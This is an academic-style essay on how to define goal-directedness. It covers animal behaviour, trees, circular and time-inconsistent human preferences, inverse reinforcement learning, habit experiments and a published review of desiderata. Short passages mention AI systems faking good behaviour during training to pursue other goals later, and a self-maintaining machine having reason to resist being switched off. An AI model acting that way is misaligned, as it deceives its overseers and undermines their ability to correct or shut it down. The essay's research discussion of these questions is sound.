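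Organisms carry out inherited adaptations and need not want offspring. Hubinger and colleagues say that plants and most other organisms aren't trying to achieve anything and merely follow rules that evolution selected in advance. People do pursue goals of their own, and some decide not to have children. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, which helps the queen's offspring. Okasha points out that a biologist who says the bee wants the queen's offspring to survive is describing the behaviour's evolutionary function. In his view, the bee doesn't want anything and is only following hormonal impulses.

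An experiment can sometimes separate an organism's goal from the benefit that selection favoured. Some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. If an experimenter changes the lighting, they follow the light. According to Okasha, moving probably benefits the plankton by helping them avoid predators. The goal of the behaviour is therefore a level of light, even if the plankton would be safer somewhere else.

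Sometimes an organism's behavior serves a goal that isn't its own. Ants infected with a liver fluke climb to the top of a blade of grass every evening and clamp themselves there, which makes a sheep more likely to eat them. This harms the ant but helps the fluke, which needs to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. Okasha concludes that an organism can be treated as an agent only if its traits mostly serve a single overall goal.

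Wilson doubts that this condition can be used to decide when to switch from the organism to its parts. In red fire ants, workers with a certain version of a gene recognise queens that lack it, probably by smell, and behead them. Biologists often explain this by attributing to the gene the goal of eliminating its rival. But the workers detect the difference and attack, so one could equally well attribute the goal to them.

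### Whether a product inherits its maker's goal

If selection did have a goal, its products might share that goal. One of Filan's readers similarly suggested that the bottle cap is *downstream* of an optimiser, even if it isn't one itself, because people who wanted to keep water in bottles designed it. On this proposal, a system that greatly increases some quantity is downstream of an optimiser of that quantity.

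Filan replied that this would make his liver downstream of an optimiser of his income, the result he had wanted to avoid. It would also make the Earth's crust downstream of an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be no Holiday Inns without the crust. The reader then added the requirement that the optimiser helped cause the system. This rules out the crust example, because nobody made the crust to build hotels on it.

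The liver is a harder case. Although selection shaped livers long before anybody had an income, a man who gives up drinking to keep his job has a healthier liver because he wants to earn money. His liver is then partly a product of his pursuit of income, and he would earn less without his liver. The liver therefore satisfies both conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing money.

The cap's designers gave it a function, which isn't the same as a goal. Okasha discusses the biologist Ernst Mayr's related point that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what their goal is. A function can explain why somebody made a thing, or why selection kept it, without implying that the thing will do anything to fulfil that function. For example, a loose cap won't tighten itself, even though its designers meant it to keep water in the bottle.

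Even a product that has goals may not share those of the process that made it. A couple who use contraception are pursuing goals with brains shaped by natural selection, but they are reducing the number of offspring they leave. Knowing how selection shaped their brains helps explain why they want sex, but anyone who assumed they had inherited the goal of reproducing would predict their behaviour badly.

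### Flint's tree

Selection acts on a whole population over many generations, but a single tree can also head towards an end state without any part of it directing the process. Flint imagined a tree in a sealed region 100 metres across in each direction, with soil below and air above. Almost every possible arrangement of the region's atoms is a uniform haze. But if the region contains a seed or a living tree of any size, it will tend towards one of the comparatively few arrangements that contain a full-grown tree. The tree's height is limited by how far the trunk can carry sugars.

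A tree will keep growing towards full size if someone moves the soil, strips off some leaves or cuts off a branch, though its final shape may differ. Flint added that a tree cut through at the base will grow a new trunk. Many broadleaved trees do this, although most pines don't. He thought no man-made system could recover from such damage as well as a tree.

He then considered what might be steering the tree's growth. Natural selection explains how trees came to exist, but it plays no part in this one's growth from seed to full size. DNA looks like a better candidate, because it stays the same throughout the tree's life and damage to it can be fatal. But every cell has its own copy, so altering a few makes little difference. DNA also does nothing without a cell to read it, and the cell depends on the rest of the tree for water and energy. Flint concluded that a tree can't be divided into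 a part that optimises and a part that is optimised.

He classed the tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent. One reader doubted that the first conclusion supports the second, since the lack of a separate steering part doesn't show that the whole tree has no goal. A tree presumably has to keep track of its surroundings to some extent to grow. The objection seems right, because a group of people can reach a decision without a leader and still have an aim.

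In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) think that goal-directedness comes from fields outside the thing that has the goal, so they don't expect to find a part that does the steering. For a seedling, the obvious fields are light and gravity. They distinguish goal-directedness from *self-direction*, and make the degree of agency depend on how many layers of fields are inside the agent. This may help distinguish a tree from the marble in a bowl. Something outside guides the marble too, but the marble has nothing inside it comparable to the chemical signals that pass between a tree's tissues.

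A tree looks less goal-directed under a test like rewiring the heater. A seedling will bend towards a blue lamp even if the lamp is too dim to feed it, because blue light itself triggers the bending. Over its life, a tree copes with far more kinds of disturbance than a thermostat does, but some of its responses are just as fixed. A single verdict on whether the tree is goal-directed hides this difference between its overall growth and the reactions that produce it.

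### Staying alive as a goal

Some biologists would say that staying alive is a more basic goal for the tree than reaching full size. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) build this idea into a general theory of agency, in which goal-directedness is a bias towards whatever keeps an organism viable. They distinguish goal-directedness from autonomy, the ability to rebuild the parts that make the organism work, and from agency, which also requires acting in anticipation of what may happen.

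They start with survival because living things are always falling apart. An enzyme in a cell drives a reaction for a while and then breaks down, and other processes in the cell have to replace it before its absence harms the cell. Those processes also depend on enzymes, so each part helps to maintain the organisation that maintains it. By contrast, people provide the parts and the purpose of a hammer or a thermostat.

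This lets López-Díaz and Gershenson separate cases that look alike from outside. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all keep themselves in a steady condition, but only the cell makes the structures that keep it steady. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it, but it can't make another wick. They also deny that an organism's purpose implies a purpose in evolution, so their theory attributes goals to organisms but not to selection.

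It is less clear that survival comes first. Pacific salmon die after they spawn, and a worker honeybee dies after stinging a mammal. Selection favoured these fatal behaviours because they helped offspring or relatives. Someone who puts survival first could reply that these animals maintain their lineage or hive, but then the goal no longer belongs to the individual whose enzymes need replacing.

DiFrisco and Gawne raise a more general objection in *Biological agency* (2025). They reject the claim that organisms have a kind of agency that physiology, development and natural selection can't explain, and find that current biology doesn't support it. López-Díaz and Gershenson partly agree, since they don't want to treat agency as an unexplained property that appears with life. They propose signs of agency that experimenters could look for, such as whether a system adjusts to a disturbance before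 the disturbance takes full effect.

A definition based on survival also fits the chess engine poorly, because the engine doesn't repair its own circuits or depend on winning to keep running. On this account, its purpose comes from its makers, like the hammer's. But knowing that the engine's goal is to win helps an opponent predict its reply to her next move just as much, whoever gave it that goal. López-Díaz and Gershenson don't restrict goals to living matter, and would allow that an artificial system could be an agent if it maintained itself in a comparable way and acted in anticipation. Such a machine might have a reason to resist being switched off even if it had never been given a task.

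## People whose aims conflict or whose beliefs are false

People are the standard example of goal-directed systems, and hardly anyone would accept a definition that excluded them. But people's choices often fail to fit any sensible utility function. For example, someone may plan to save money and then spend it the same evening. People also have false beliefs, which can lead them further from what they want.

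### Preferences that go in a circle

Suppose Maya is comparing three phones. Phone A has the best battery, followed by B and then C. Phone B has the best camera, followed by C and then A. Phone C is the lightest, followed by A and then B. Between any two phones, Maya prefers the one that is better on at least two of these three counts, so she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

She starts with phone C. She pays a dealer $1 to swap it for B, another $1 to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. She now has the phone she started with and $3 less, and the dealer can offer the same trades again.

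As with the person who paid to swap drinks in a circle, no utility function over the phones fits Maya's choices. A utility function over whole histories does fit them, but a function of that kind also fits a rock. A definition that requires exact utility maximisation therefore either excludes Maya or includes everything. Excluding her looks like a false negative, since she had a reason for every swap. A real shopper would probably notice the loss after a round or two and stop, but her preferences between the phones might still be circular.

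### Preferences that change with time

Tom's preferences go wrong in a different way. He values a future payment at its amount divided by one plus the delay in days.

| When the smaller payment is due | Value of $100 then | Value of $150 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 100/1 = 100 | 150/2 = 75 |
| In ten days | 100/11 = 9.09 | 150/12 = 12.50 |

Tom would take $100 now over $150 tomorrow, but would rather have $150 in eleven days than $100 in ten. His preference reverses as he waits. One day before the smaller payment is due, both are worth $50 to him, and on the day it is due he takes the $100.

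This can't happen to someone who discounts *exponentially*, meaning that each extra day of delay cuts a payment's value by the same proportion. If that proportion is 10 per cent, $150 a day later is worth 1.35 times as much as $100, whether the $100 is due today or in ten days. Tom's rule is a form of *hyperbolic* discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive work in the behavioural sciences suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better than exponential discounting does.

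Tom can lose money this way, as Maya did. Today he would pay up to $3.41 to have someone cancel the $100 offer so that he can't give in to it. Ten days later he would pay up to $25 to get the offer back. Someone who charged him $3 for the first service and $20 for the second would leave him with $77, although he could have had $100 by buying neither service and $150 by waiting.

Tom also scores badly on coherence, one of Ngo's six traits, because he doesn't carry out the plan he judged best. The low score is a reasonable warning that Tom's plans are a poor guide to his behaviour. But it could also suggest that he hardly cares about money, even though he is trying to get the most value he can on both days. Similarly, someone torn between a job abroad and a sick father may have low coherence because she cares so much about both that she makes and abandons a plan every week.

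### Allowing for mistakes

The usual repair is to assume *noisy rationality*, as MEG does, so that people tend to choose the better option but sometimes slip.

Assuming that Maya is noisily rational doesn't help. Suppose a modeller treats each swap as a choice between two phones, ignores the dollar, and lets utility depend only on which phone she ends up with. To predict the first two swaps confidently, the modeller must value B above C and A above B, but that makes the third swap very unlikely. The best compromise is to value all three phones equally and give each swap a probability of ½. Maya's MEG is then zero, as if she had tossed a coin each time, although her choices are perfectly predictable. Three equally predictable choices that fitted one ranking would score 3 × 0.693 ≈ 2.08.

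A noisy exponential discounting model doesn't fit Tom's choices either. Any such model that predicts he will probably take the $100 today also predicts he will probably choose $100 in ten days over $150 in eleven.

People's mistakes often follow a pattern that random noise doesn't account for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, warn that repeated mistakes mislead methods that assume noisy rationality. For example, a man might forget his umbrella on ten wet mornings in a row. If the model assigns each lapse a probability of one in ten, it assigns ten in a row a probability of one in ten billion, so a researcher who trusted the model would conclude that he prefers to get wet.

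A researcher can also build a particular mistake into the model. Armstrong and Mindermann describe methods that infer someone's preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting. This helps only if the researcher has thought of the right bias. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before conclusions about the reward become faulty. Even the right model may not be enough. In their paper on discounting, Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of someone like Tom generally contains too little information to identify the policy that would be best for him.

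Another repair divides the person into competing subsystems. Maya could consist of three judges, one for battery life, one for the camera and one for weight. Each judge ranks the phones consistently and so has an ordinary utility function, and Maya's preferences become circular only when the judges vote. Tom could likewise consist of a patient planner and an impulsive spender. This explains how someone can have definite goals and still behave inconsistently, but a researcher who can invent subsystems freely can explain any behaviour, as Shah did with utility functions. Researchers therefore need independent evidence that the subsystems exist, such as brain damage that affects one but not the other.

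### Clean and messy goal-directedness

In a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of having a goal. In *clean* goal-directedness, one part of a system holds the goal, and a separate part works out how to achieve whatever goal it is given. The chess engine is like this, so a programmer could make it play to lose by adding a minus sign. In *messy* goal-directedness, the behaviour comes from a tangle of impulses, habits and rules of thumb, and it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are abilities or beliefs.

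Carlsmith suspects that people are somewhere in the middle. They can reason through an unfamiliar task and often do a decent job the first time. But someone may have no desire for a cookie until she passes the jar, and then take one without deciding to. Rules of thumb can also work better than reasoning. A bond trader who has absorbed the right rules may beat a colleague who thinks through every trade, although the same rules might ruin him in another market.

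In another of his examples, two equally strong and intelligent people apply to work on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and plans to give his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or money but enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because the compassion that led Bob to take the job will also make him horrified by the work, which will distract him.

Bob is a problem for the measure by Everitt and colleagues, which divides what a system achieves by what it could achieve, because his score would depend on how they tested his ability. If they had him stack empty cages, he would look capable of much more than he does on the farm and would seem half-hearted. A test with live animals might show that he is doing all he can.

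Carlsmith says the distinction isn't fully clear to him, since even the cleanest planner consists of small computations that don't seem to pursue anything. The distinction also doesn't specify when a tangle becomes too messy to have goals. But he connects it with whether a system keeps promoting its goal when circumstances change, which doesn't require consistency. Systems whose apparent goal-directedness breaks down under small changes are "sphex-ish", after a wasp that is said to repeat its inspection of its burrow each time someone moves its prey. Tom would do well on such a test, because if the bank that owes him money moved to another street, he would go there.

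### Separating wants from errors

All these repairs explain someone's behaviour by separating what she wants from how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't infer both from her behaviour, even if we prefer simple explanations.

They call the rule that turns a person's wants into behaviour a *planner*. It includes all of her skill and all of her biases. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation, and applying a planner p to R produces the policy p(R). They suppose that an observer already knows the person's policy π in every situation, and ask which pairs (p, R) satisfy p(R) = π.

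Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. The obvious remedy is to choose the simplest pair, meaning the one with the shortest program. But the observer can build three absurd pairs directly from the policy:

- The person wants nothing, so R is always 0, and her planner is a fixed list of what she does.
- R gives 1 to the action she takes and 0 to any other, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
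- R gives −1 to the action she takes and 0 to any other, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

None of the three absurd pairs can be much more complicated than the simplest pair. Suppose the simplest pair takes a million bits to write down. Running its planner on its reward function produces π, and a short piece of extra code turns π into any of the three. If that code takes 200 bits, none of the three needs more than 1,000,200 bits. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any pair arbitrarily short or long.

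To get a fourth pair, the observer takes the sensible one, changes the sign of its reward function and makes its planner treat each reward as its opposite. The two changes cancel out, so the predicted behaviour is the same, and the program is hardly any longer. The observer therefore can't distinguish a man who wants to be healthy and mostly looks after himself from a man who wants to be ill and mostly acts against that aim. Asking him which he wants doesn't resolve this, because his answer is part of his behaviour and the reversed pair predicts it too.

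A mistake here could make an attempt to help him go badly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that for any policy a helper follows, there is some possible reward function under which the loss is at least half the worst loss possible under any policy and reward function.

The proof shows that the absurd pairs are close to the shortest possible, but Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is longer. They argue that a sensible pair must contain a lot of detail about people's biases. In one experiment they describe, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair must specify the size of each such effect and count it as an error. People also disagree about what is rational, and can change their minds about it within one conversation.

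A critic objected that this doesn't show that the sensible pair is longer than the alternatives. A human brain is so complicated that even the shortest program for its behaviour must be very long, and the sensible pair might be that program. The critic also thought the same reasoning would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists explain events by laws of nature and initial conditions, and someone could equally well put the whole history of the universe into the laws and leave the initial conditions empty.

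In reply, Armstrong accepted that the first half of the argument has much stronger formal support than the second. He agreed that a little extra information would exclude the three absurd pairs, but expected others almost as absurd to take their place. He also pointed out that the reversed pair alone is enough to cause a problem.

He seems right about the reversed pair, and it matters when the question is what a person's goal is, because the answer must distinguish health from illness. It may not matter when the question is only how goal-directed the person is, since MEG is designed to give the same score to seeking cheese and avoiding it. The pair in which the person wants nothing is a bigger problem for that second question. It implies that a description with goals can be simpler than one without them by at most a small fixed amount, which is the limit Orseau and colleagues found when they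 compared agents with devices.

People nevertheless judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. For example, people might assume that a smoker's regret is better evidence of what he wants than his lighting a cigarette. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few simple assumptions like this would be enough to infer the rest from data.

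### From goal to habit

The idea of competing subsystems needs independent evidence, and experiments on rats provide some. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food looks goal-directed, but the sight of the lever might simply trigger the pressing. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes *outcome devaluation*, a test that Adams and Dickinson developed to tell the difference.

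Experimenters first train rats to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, they make the pellets less attractive, either by letting the rats eat many of them or by giving the rats a drug that makes them feel sick after eating them. They then return the rats to the lever and count how often they press it. The lever now delivers no food, because a rat that received a pellet could learn from it that pressing was no longer worthwhile. A rat should therefore press less only if it already knows that pressing brings pellets and takes into account that it no longer wants them.

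After moderate training, rats press less for the devalued food, but after extensive training they keep pressing for it. Dickinson and his colleagues were the first to show this effect of long training, and they took it to mean that the pressing had become a habit.

*Stimulus control of habits* reports an experiment that helps to exclude the possibility that the second group of rats still wanted the pellets. Some rats received lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and came to eat far fewer sucrose pellets than rats given ordinary salt. Both groups pressed the levers about equally often when the levers delivered nothing, but the rats given lithium chloride pressed less when the levers delivered pellets again. These rats did dislike the pellets, but this affected their pressing only once the pellets appeared.

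Psychologists often explain these results with two systems, one that chooses actions for their outcomes and one that responds to familiar cues. Repetition shifts control from the first to the second. According to de Wit and colleagues, studies of brain damage in rodents support this division, so the two systems are more than a convenient way to describe the behaviour.

A rat can therefore press the same lever with a goal one month and from habit the next, so a single verdict on the rat would be wrong part of the time. MEG cannot detect the change while the pellets stay attractive, because both kinds of pressing earn food. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers behaviour only in the circumstances where it was observed. They suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones that also predict behaviour well in those circumstances. Outcome devaluation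 is such an intervention. It changes the outcome's value to the rat, whereas rewiring a thermostat's heater changes what the action does.

### Whether overtraining works on people

Researchers have found it very hard to produce the effect of long training in people. Tricomi and colleagues produced it in a 2009 experiment in which 31 people learned to press keys for two snacks, some training for one day and others for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. Afterwards, those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing.

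De Wit and colleagues tried five times to find such an effect and failed each time. In one attempt, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had two training trials with each warning signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the shocks to one wrist, told the students it was safe, and showed the signals again. The students with more training were no more likely to press the pedal that no longer mattered. Two of the other attempts repeated Tricomi's design.

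Two later groups also failed to replicate Tricomi's result. Most of their participants kept pressing for the devalued food however long they had trained, so the groups concluded that one day of training was enough to create a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these participants still wanted the food. Participants knew that nobody would make them eat it straight away, and some might have wanted to save it for later.

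To test this, they replaced the food with money and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. Among 107 students, those who trained for three days adjusted about as well as those who trained for one, and most people in both groups stopped pressing for the losing outcome. People who kept pressing were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the two earlier data sets, they again found that people seemed more habitual when the devaluation had worked less well on them, although they hadn't planned this analysis.

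These failures don't show that people lack habits. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also found no effect of longer training, but it suggests that a measurable habit may take weeks or months to form. It adds that the effect doesn't always replicate in animals either. In another task, described by Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, people fell back on an old response when they had to react quickly but chose correctly when they had more time. If that is right, a person can switch between habit and goal-directed control within seconds.

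A participant who misunderstood the instructions was probably trying to earn money rather than acting from habit. She had a false belief about which key would earn it. Counting her as habitual would be a false negative in a test of goal-directedness, caused by assuming that she knew what the experimenter knew.

### Looking for something that isn't there

Suppose a woman searches her flat for keys she left on a bus. Her search is obviously goal-directed, even though the keys aren't there. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this problem, the missing goal-object, against the theory of Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. The torpedo in their example is guided by feedback from its target, but the woman receives no signals from her keys.

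A defender could say that her goal is to have the keys in her hand, and that feedback about her empty hand keeps her searching. This answer is reasonable, but it requires an internal state that represents the goal, as Okasha suggested for the salmon whose stream has dried up.

Rajcic and Søgaard give a modern version of the problem, in which a mouse searches for cheese that isn't there. MEG is zero for any goal outside an agent's influence, so the mouse scores zero even when it is searching hard. Rajcic and Søgaard instead object that the behavioural definition is too permissive, because it makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence, but a score of zero means that the agent is not goal-directed towards such things.

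Suppose an experimenter rubs cheese on one side of the grid, chosen at random, and then takes the cheese away. The mouse always goes towards the smell. If utility is +1 for cheese and −1 for none, the mouse's expected utility is −1 whichever way it goes, so it scores the same as a mouse that wanders at random.

The score changes if the modeller uses the mouse's beliefs instead of the facts. The mouse might believe there is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the side with the smell and a 10% chance that it is on the other side. Going towards the smell then has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and going the other way has −0.8. The mouse always takes the better option, so its score is 0.69, the same as for a mouse that always gets real cheese.

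Using beliefs in this way is difficult in practice. Computing MEG requires being able to try out different policies in the environment, and nobody can put a mouse into the environment it imagines. The modeller would have to find out what the mouse expects and then simulate that.

The mouse may instead like the smell itself and have no false belief, which would predict its movements equally well. The experimenter could repeat the trial until the mouse has had time to learn that the smell no longer means cheese. If it then stops following the smell, it was probably after cheese. If it continues, it may have liked the smell or acted from habit, and the experimenter would need a further experiment to distinguish the two.

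### Alice's button

A false belief can make someone's efforts useless, as it does for the mouse, but it can also make her bring about the opposite of what she wants. A reply to Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes Alice, who has spent her whole life in a room with one button. People outside have told her that pressing it creates nice paintings, and have given her overwhelming evidence for this. Alice likes paintings, so she presses the button regularly, but it actually destroys nice paintings.

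Anyone who judges Alice by her results will think she wants to destroy paintings. The reply makes this point about Kosoy's measure, which looks for a goal that a policy serves well. MEG gives a similar result. Suppose Alice can press the button or leave it alone, and the utility function gives +1 for a new painting, −1 for a ruined one, and 0 if she leaves the button alone. She always presses it, which is the worse option, so she gets the highest possible score, 0.69. If scores for doing worse than chance are made negative, hers is −0.69, and she counts as strongly averse to paintings.

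The reply discusses two ways of taking Alice's beliefs into account. One is to choose a single prior for all agents and update it on everything Alice has seen about the button. In most possible worlds where people receive such thorough proofs, the proofs are genuine, so pressing the button looks like a good way to get paintings. This method identifies the right goal without examining Alice's internal states.

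But a common prior is unfair to anyone who starts from different assumptions. Suppose Ben grew up in a similar room, likes paintings as much as Alice does, and began life convinced that strangers always lie. He would refuse to press the button. Judged by the common prior, he would appear to dislike paintings or to be very bad at getting them, although his choice makes sense given his beliefs.

The other way is to use the agent's own prior. That gives the right answer for both Alice and Ben, but somebody has to discover that prior. It also requires knowing how the agent divides up the world, since Alice's idea of a nice painting may not match the observer's. The reply calls this problem *ontology identification* and describes it as the central difficulty.

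Alice is also an everyday example of Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair. "She likes paintings and thinks the button creates them" predicts the same presses as "she hates paintings and knows the button destroys them". The two descriptions are about equally long, so we can't choose between them by simplicity. An observer has good reason to prefer the first only with evidence beyond the presses, such as what Alice has been told.

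An experimenter could also open the door and show Alice the ruined canvases. If she likes paintings and believes what she sees, she will stop pressing the button, whereas a vandal would keep pressing it.

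## The requirements drawn up in published reviews

Verdicts on particular systems can refute a definition, but they give little idea of what a better one would need, so several writers have drawn up general requirements, or desiderata. Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman set out five in a January 2021 review. They looked for recurring ideas about goal-directedness in work on AI alignment, philosophy and psychology, and turned each into a test that could count against a proposed definition.

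The reviewers did not claim that the tests were right. Shah wrote in a newsletter that the review identified five properties that should be true of a goal-directed system. Shimi, one of the three reviewers, objected that they had only extracted these properties from other people's work, so that anyone proposing a definition would have to deal with them. Shah changed his wording. The reviewers assumed that goal-directedness comes in different levels, but not that the levels form a single scale, since some may not be comparable.

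### Which goals count

One requirement is that a definition must either restrict which utility functions count as goals or describe goals in some other way. Otherwise the rock and the twitching robot would both count as having goals, because Shah's construction supplies a utility function for each. The reviewers looked for objections to the construction and found disagreement only about its implications.

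Simplicity is the most popular restriction on utility functions. Hoagy, a forum contributor, proposed another, which accepts a class of utility functions only if the system's available actions systematically change how much expected utility it can get. This excludes a function that assigns zero to everything and a stone that can't move. But neither restriction excludes the goal of staying put if the modeller counts rolling left or right among the stone's available actions.

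Ngo would define goals in terms of the system's own concepts instead of utility functions. These goals could include rules of conduct as well as outcomes, such as a person's goal of never lying. However, the definition might once again count an agent that picks actions beginning with the letter A as goal-directed, if the agent has that concept. Nobody has a reliable way to find the concepts inside a trained network. The reviewers were somewhat encouraged by work by Tan Zhi-Xuan and others, who described goals as logical relations in a planning language. Their program inferred goals from behaviour better than a standard method did, and its inferences were strikingly similar to people's.

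### Explaining and predicting

A definition should also provide a way to explain behaviour by goals. The more goal-directed a system is, the more these explanations should improve on mechanical ones, by being more accurate or taking less effort. The physicist Max Tegmark used this idea to define goal-oriented behaviour as "behavior more easily explained via its effects than via its cause". In his example, Newton's laws give the simplest explanation of a football's flight, but the simplest explanation of the kick is that the player wants her team to score.

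Explaining behaviour by goals helps least with the falling stone, more with the thermostat and most with the Go program, so the test ranks their goal-directedness in the same order as most people would.

Orseau and colleagues found a fixed limit on how much shorter a description by goals can be. If the test measures the advantage only by length, a system that has reached that limit could not score any higher by being more goal-directed.

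The advantage also depends on how much the observer knows. Shah pointed out that "an agent seeking a goal" is one of the simplest models people can build of a system, and that they refine it as they learn more. An engineer who has studied a chess engine for a year will rely less on the assumption that it wants to win, even though the engine hasn't changed.

People are also too quick to explain things by goals. The reviewers' example was ELIZA, an early program that played a psychologist by spotting keywords and rephrasing users' remarks as questions. Users quickly became attached to the program, even though its mechanism was very simple. The test therefore has to compare how well the explanations work, rather than favor the one that comes to mind first.

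### Adapting to change

The reviewers found nobody who denied that a goal-directed system adapts when its environment changes, at least if it is reasonably competent. They therefore used as a test the requirement that adaptation should increase with goal-directedness. Much of their evidence came from psychologists' work on goals and habits, and the rats that pressed less for devalued pellets fit the test well.

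This test also works for Filan's example of the liver. If an employer began paying a man whether or not he was fit to work, his liver would function as before, so the test rules out raising his income as the liver's goal. Regulating the blood remains a possible goal because the liver does respond to changes in the blood.

If Block was right about his robot, which would adapt to anything, then adaptation isn't sufficient for having a goal. The reviewers also left open what kind of adaptation should count. A chess tablebase can handle every legal move but not a new rule about stalemate. A tree can recover from losing a branch, but its seedlings will bend towards a lamp that is of no use to them. Anyone designing a single measure of adaptation would have to decide how much weight to give each change.

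### Looking far ahead

The fourth test is that systems should consider longer timescales as they become more goal-directed. The reviewers admitted that this idea appears mostly in writing on AI alignment. Dennett and the psychologists would still count a system as goal-directed if it considered only the immediate effects of its actions.

Alignment researchers care whether a system considers distant effects because the dangers they worry about depend on it. For example, a system that behaves well during training so that it can pursue another goal later must take the future into account. Ngo included scale among his six traits for a similar reason. Shah's list of AI designs that aren't goal-directed includes systems that care only about their supervisor's short-term preferences.

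An ordinary thermostat doesn't consider the future, so it does as badly as possible on this test. The chess engine is harder to place because it looks far ahead, but only within the game. The test also ranks it above an engine that searches fewer moves ahead, although both seem equally directed at winning. Tom clearly wants money, even though he takes $100 today over $150 tomorrow.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* drops this requirement. It treats far-sighted systems as more dangerous than near-sighted ones but no more goal-directed, because a single discount parameter may be the only difference between them. With a parameter of 0.9, a reward a hundred steps away is worth about 1/38,000 of an immediate one; with 0.999, it is worth about nine-tenths. Changing the parameter would greatly alter a planning program's behavior but not its search or its goal.

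A theorem about MEG gives another reason to doubt that far-sightedness belongs in a measure. Suppose a woman is saving for a house, and her decisions this month affect next year's purchase only through her bank balance at the end of the month. MacDermott and colleagues proved that in such cases the decisions score at least as high for some goal about the balance as for any goal about the house. A researcher can therefore find evidence of a distant goal without waiting a year, but can't tell from the balance alone whether the woman wants a house or just likes having money in the bank.

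### Ability and efficiency

The reviewers divided competence into two parts. *Ideal accomplishment* is how fully a system can achieve its goal, such as whether it can beat a range of chess opponents. *Efficiency* is how fast it moves towards the goal, such as how many moves it needs to win. They concluded that ideal accomplishment should only be a minimum requirement, because an observer can't identify the goal of a hopelessly incompetent system from its behaviour. Efficiency should increase with goal-directedness.

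The weak chess engine supports the first half of this test, since it tries to win as much as a strong one does. Everitt and colleagues' measure satisfies it, since a weak engine can score 1. Scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A negative score means the system did worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the experimenters misjudged what the system could do.

Requiring even a minimum level of accomplishment excludes some cases of goal-directedness, such as the woman searching her flat for keys she left on a bus. The reviewers noted that definitions based on internal structure don't need this requirement, because a goal can exist inside a system without showing in its behaviour.

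They raised a possible objection to the second half themselves. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilizers*, systems that choose at random among the better options instead of always taking the best. Suppose a quantilizer ranks 1,000 plans for making paper clips and picks one of the top 100 at random. The plan will probably work well, and there is only a 1 per cent chance that it will be the most extreme one, which might have terrible side effects. The quantilizer gives up efficiency but keeps most of its ability to achieve the goal. If such systems work, efficiency may have more to do with the dangers of pursuing a goal than with having one.

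### How four proposals scored

The reviewers applied the tests to four proposals, and the table summarises their verdicts. They credited the utility-maximising version of the intentional stance to Ronny, and the only test they discussed separately for that version was the one about goals.

| Test | Intentional stance | Utility-maximising version | Ngo's six traits | Kosoy's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
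| Restricts goals | Leaves "goal" undefined | Yes, by requiring a simpler explanation | Promising but hard to judge | Uses pairs of a utility function and a prior |
| Explains by goals | Yes | As for the intentional stance | Yes | Clear only for perfect scores |
| Adaptation | Yes | As for the intentional stance | Yes | Yes |
| Long timescales | Not addressed | As for the intentional stance | Yes | Not addressed |
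| Competence | Yes | As for the intentional stance | Yes | Yes |

The reviewers' main complaint about the intentional stance was that Dennett never said precisely what makes one explanation better than another. Ngo's traits did well on most tests, but the reviewers thought his account focused on how goal-directedness arises and was less useful for predicting what a system would do. They found no source besides Ngo that required self-awareness, so they left it off their list.

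The reviewers considered the utility-maximising version and Kosoy's measure the most promising. Neither mentions long timescales. Ngo's traits do, but they were not among the reviewers' favourites. This suggests that the reviewers didn't treat far-sightedness as essential.

The utility-maximising version does worse on some of the cases than on the tests. It does not handle Maya's circular preferences between phones well. Its pass on adaptation is also uncertain, because the calculation by Orseau and colleagues cannot distinguish a tablebase from a search program that makes the same moves unless the observations include a change in the rules.

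Kosoy's measure passed the competence test because she gave the reviewers a short proof. Suppose two policies have the same goal, and the first has the higher score, g₁. Any policy that does at least as well as the first needs a description at least g₁ bits longer than that of the goal and beliefs. Since the second policy scores less than g₁, some policy that does at least as well as the second has a description less than g₁ bits longer. That policy must do worse than the first, so the second must too.

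The proof shows that a higher score means higher expected utility. The reviewers called this efficiency, but in chess expected utility is the chance of winning, which they classed as ideal accomplishment in their own example. If ability should matter only as a minimum requirement, Kosoy's measure fails that half of the test, because a weak engine that does its best scores lower than a strong one.

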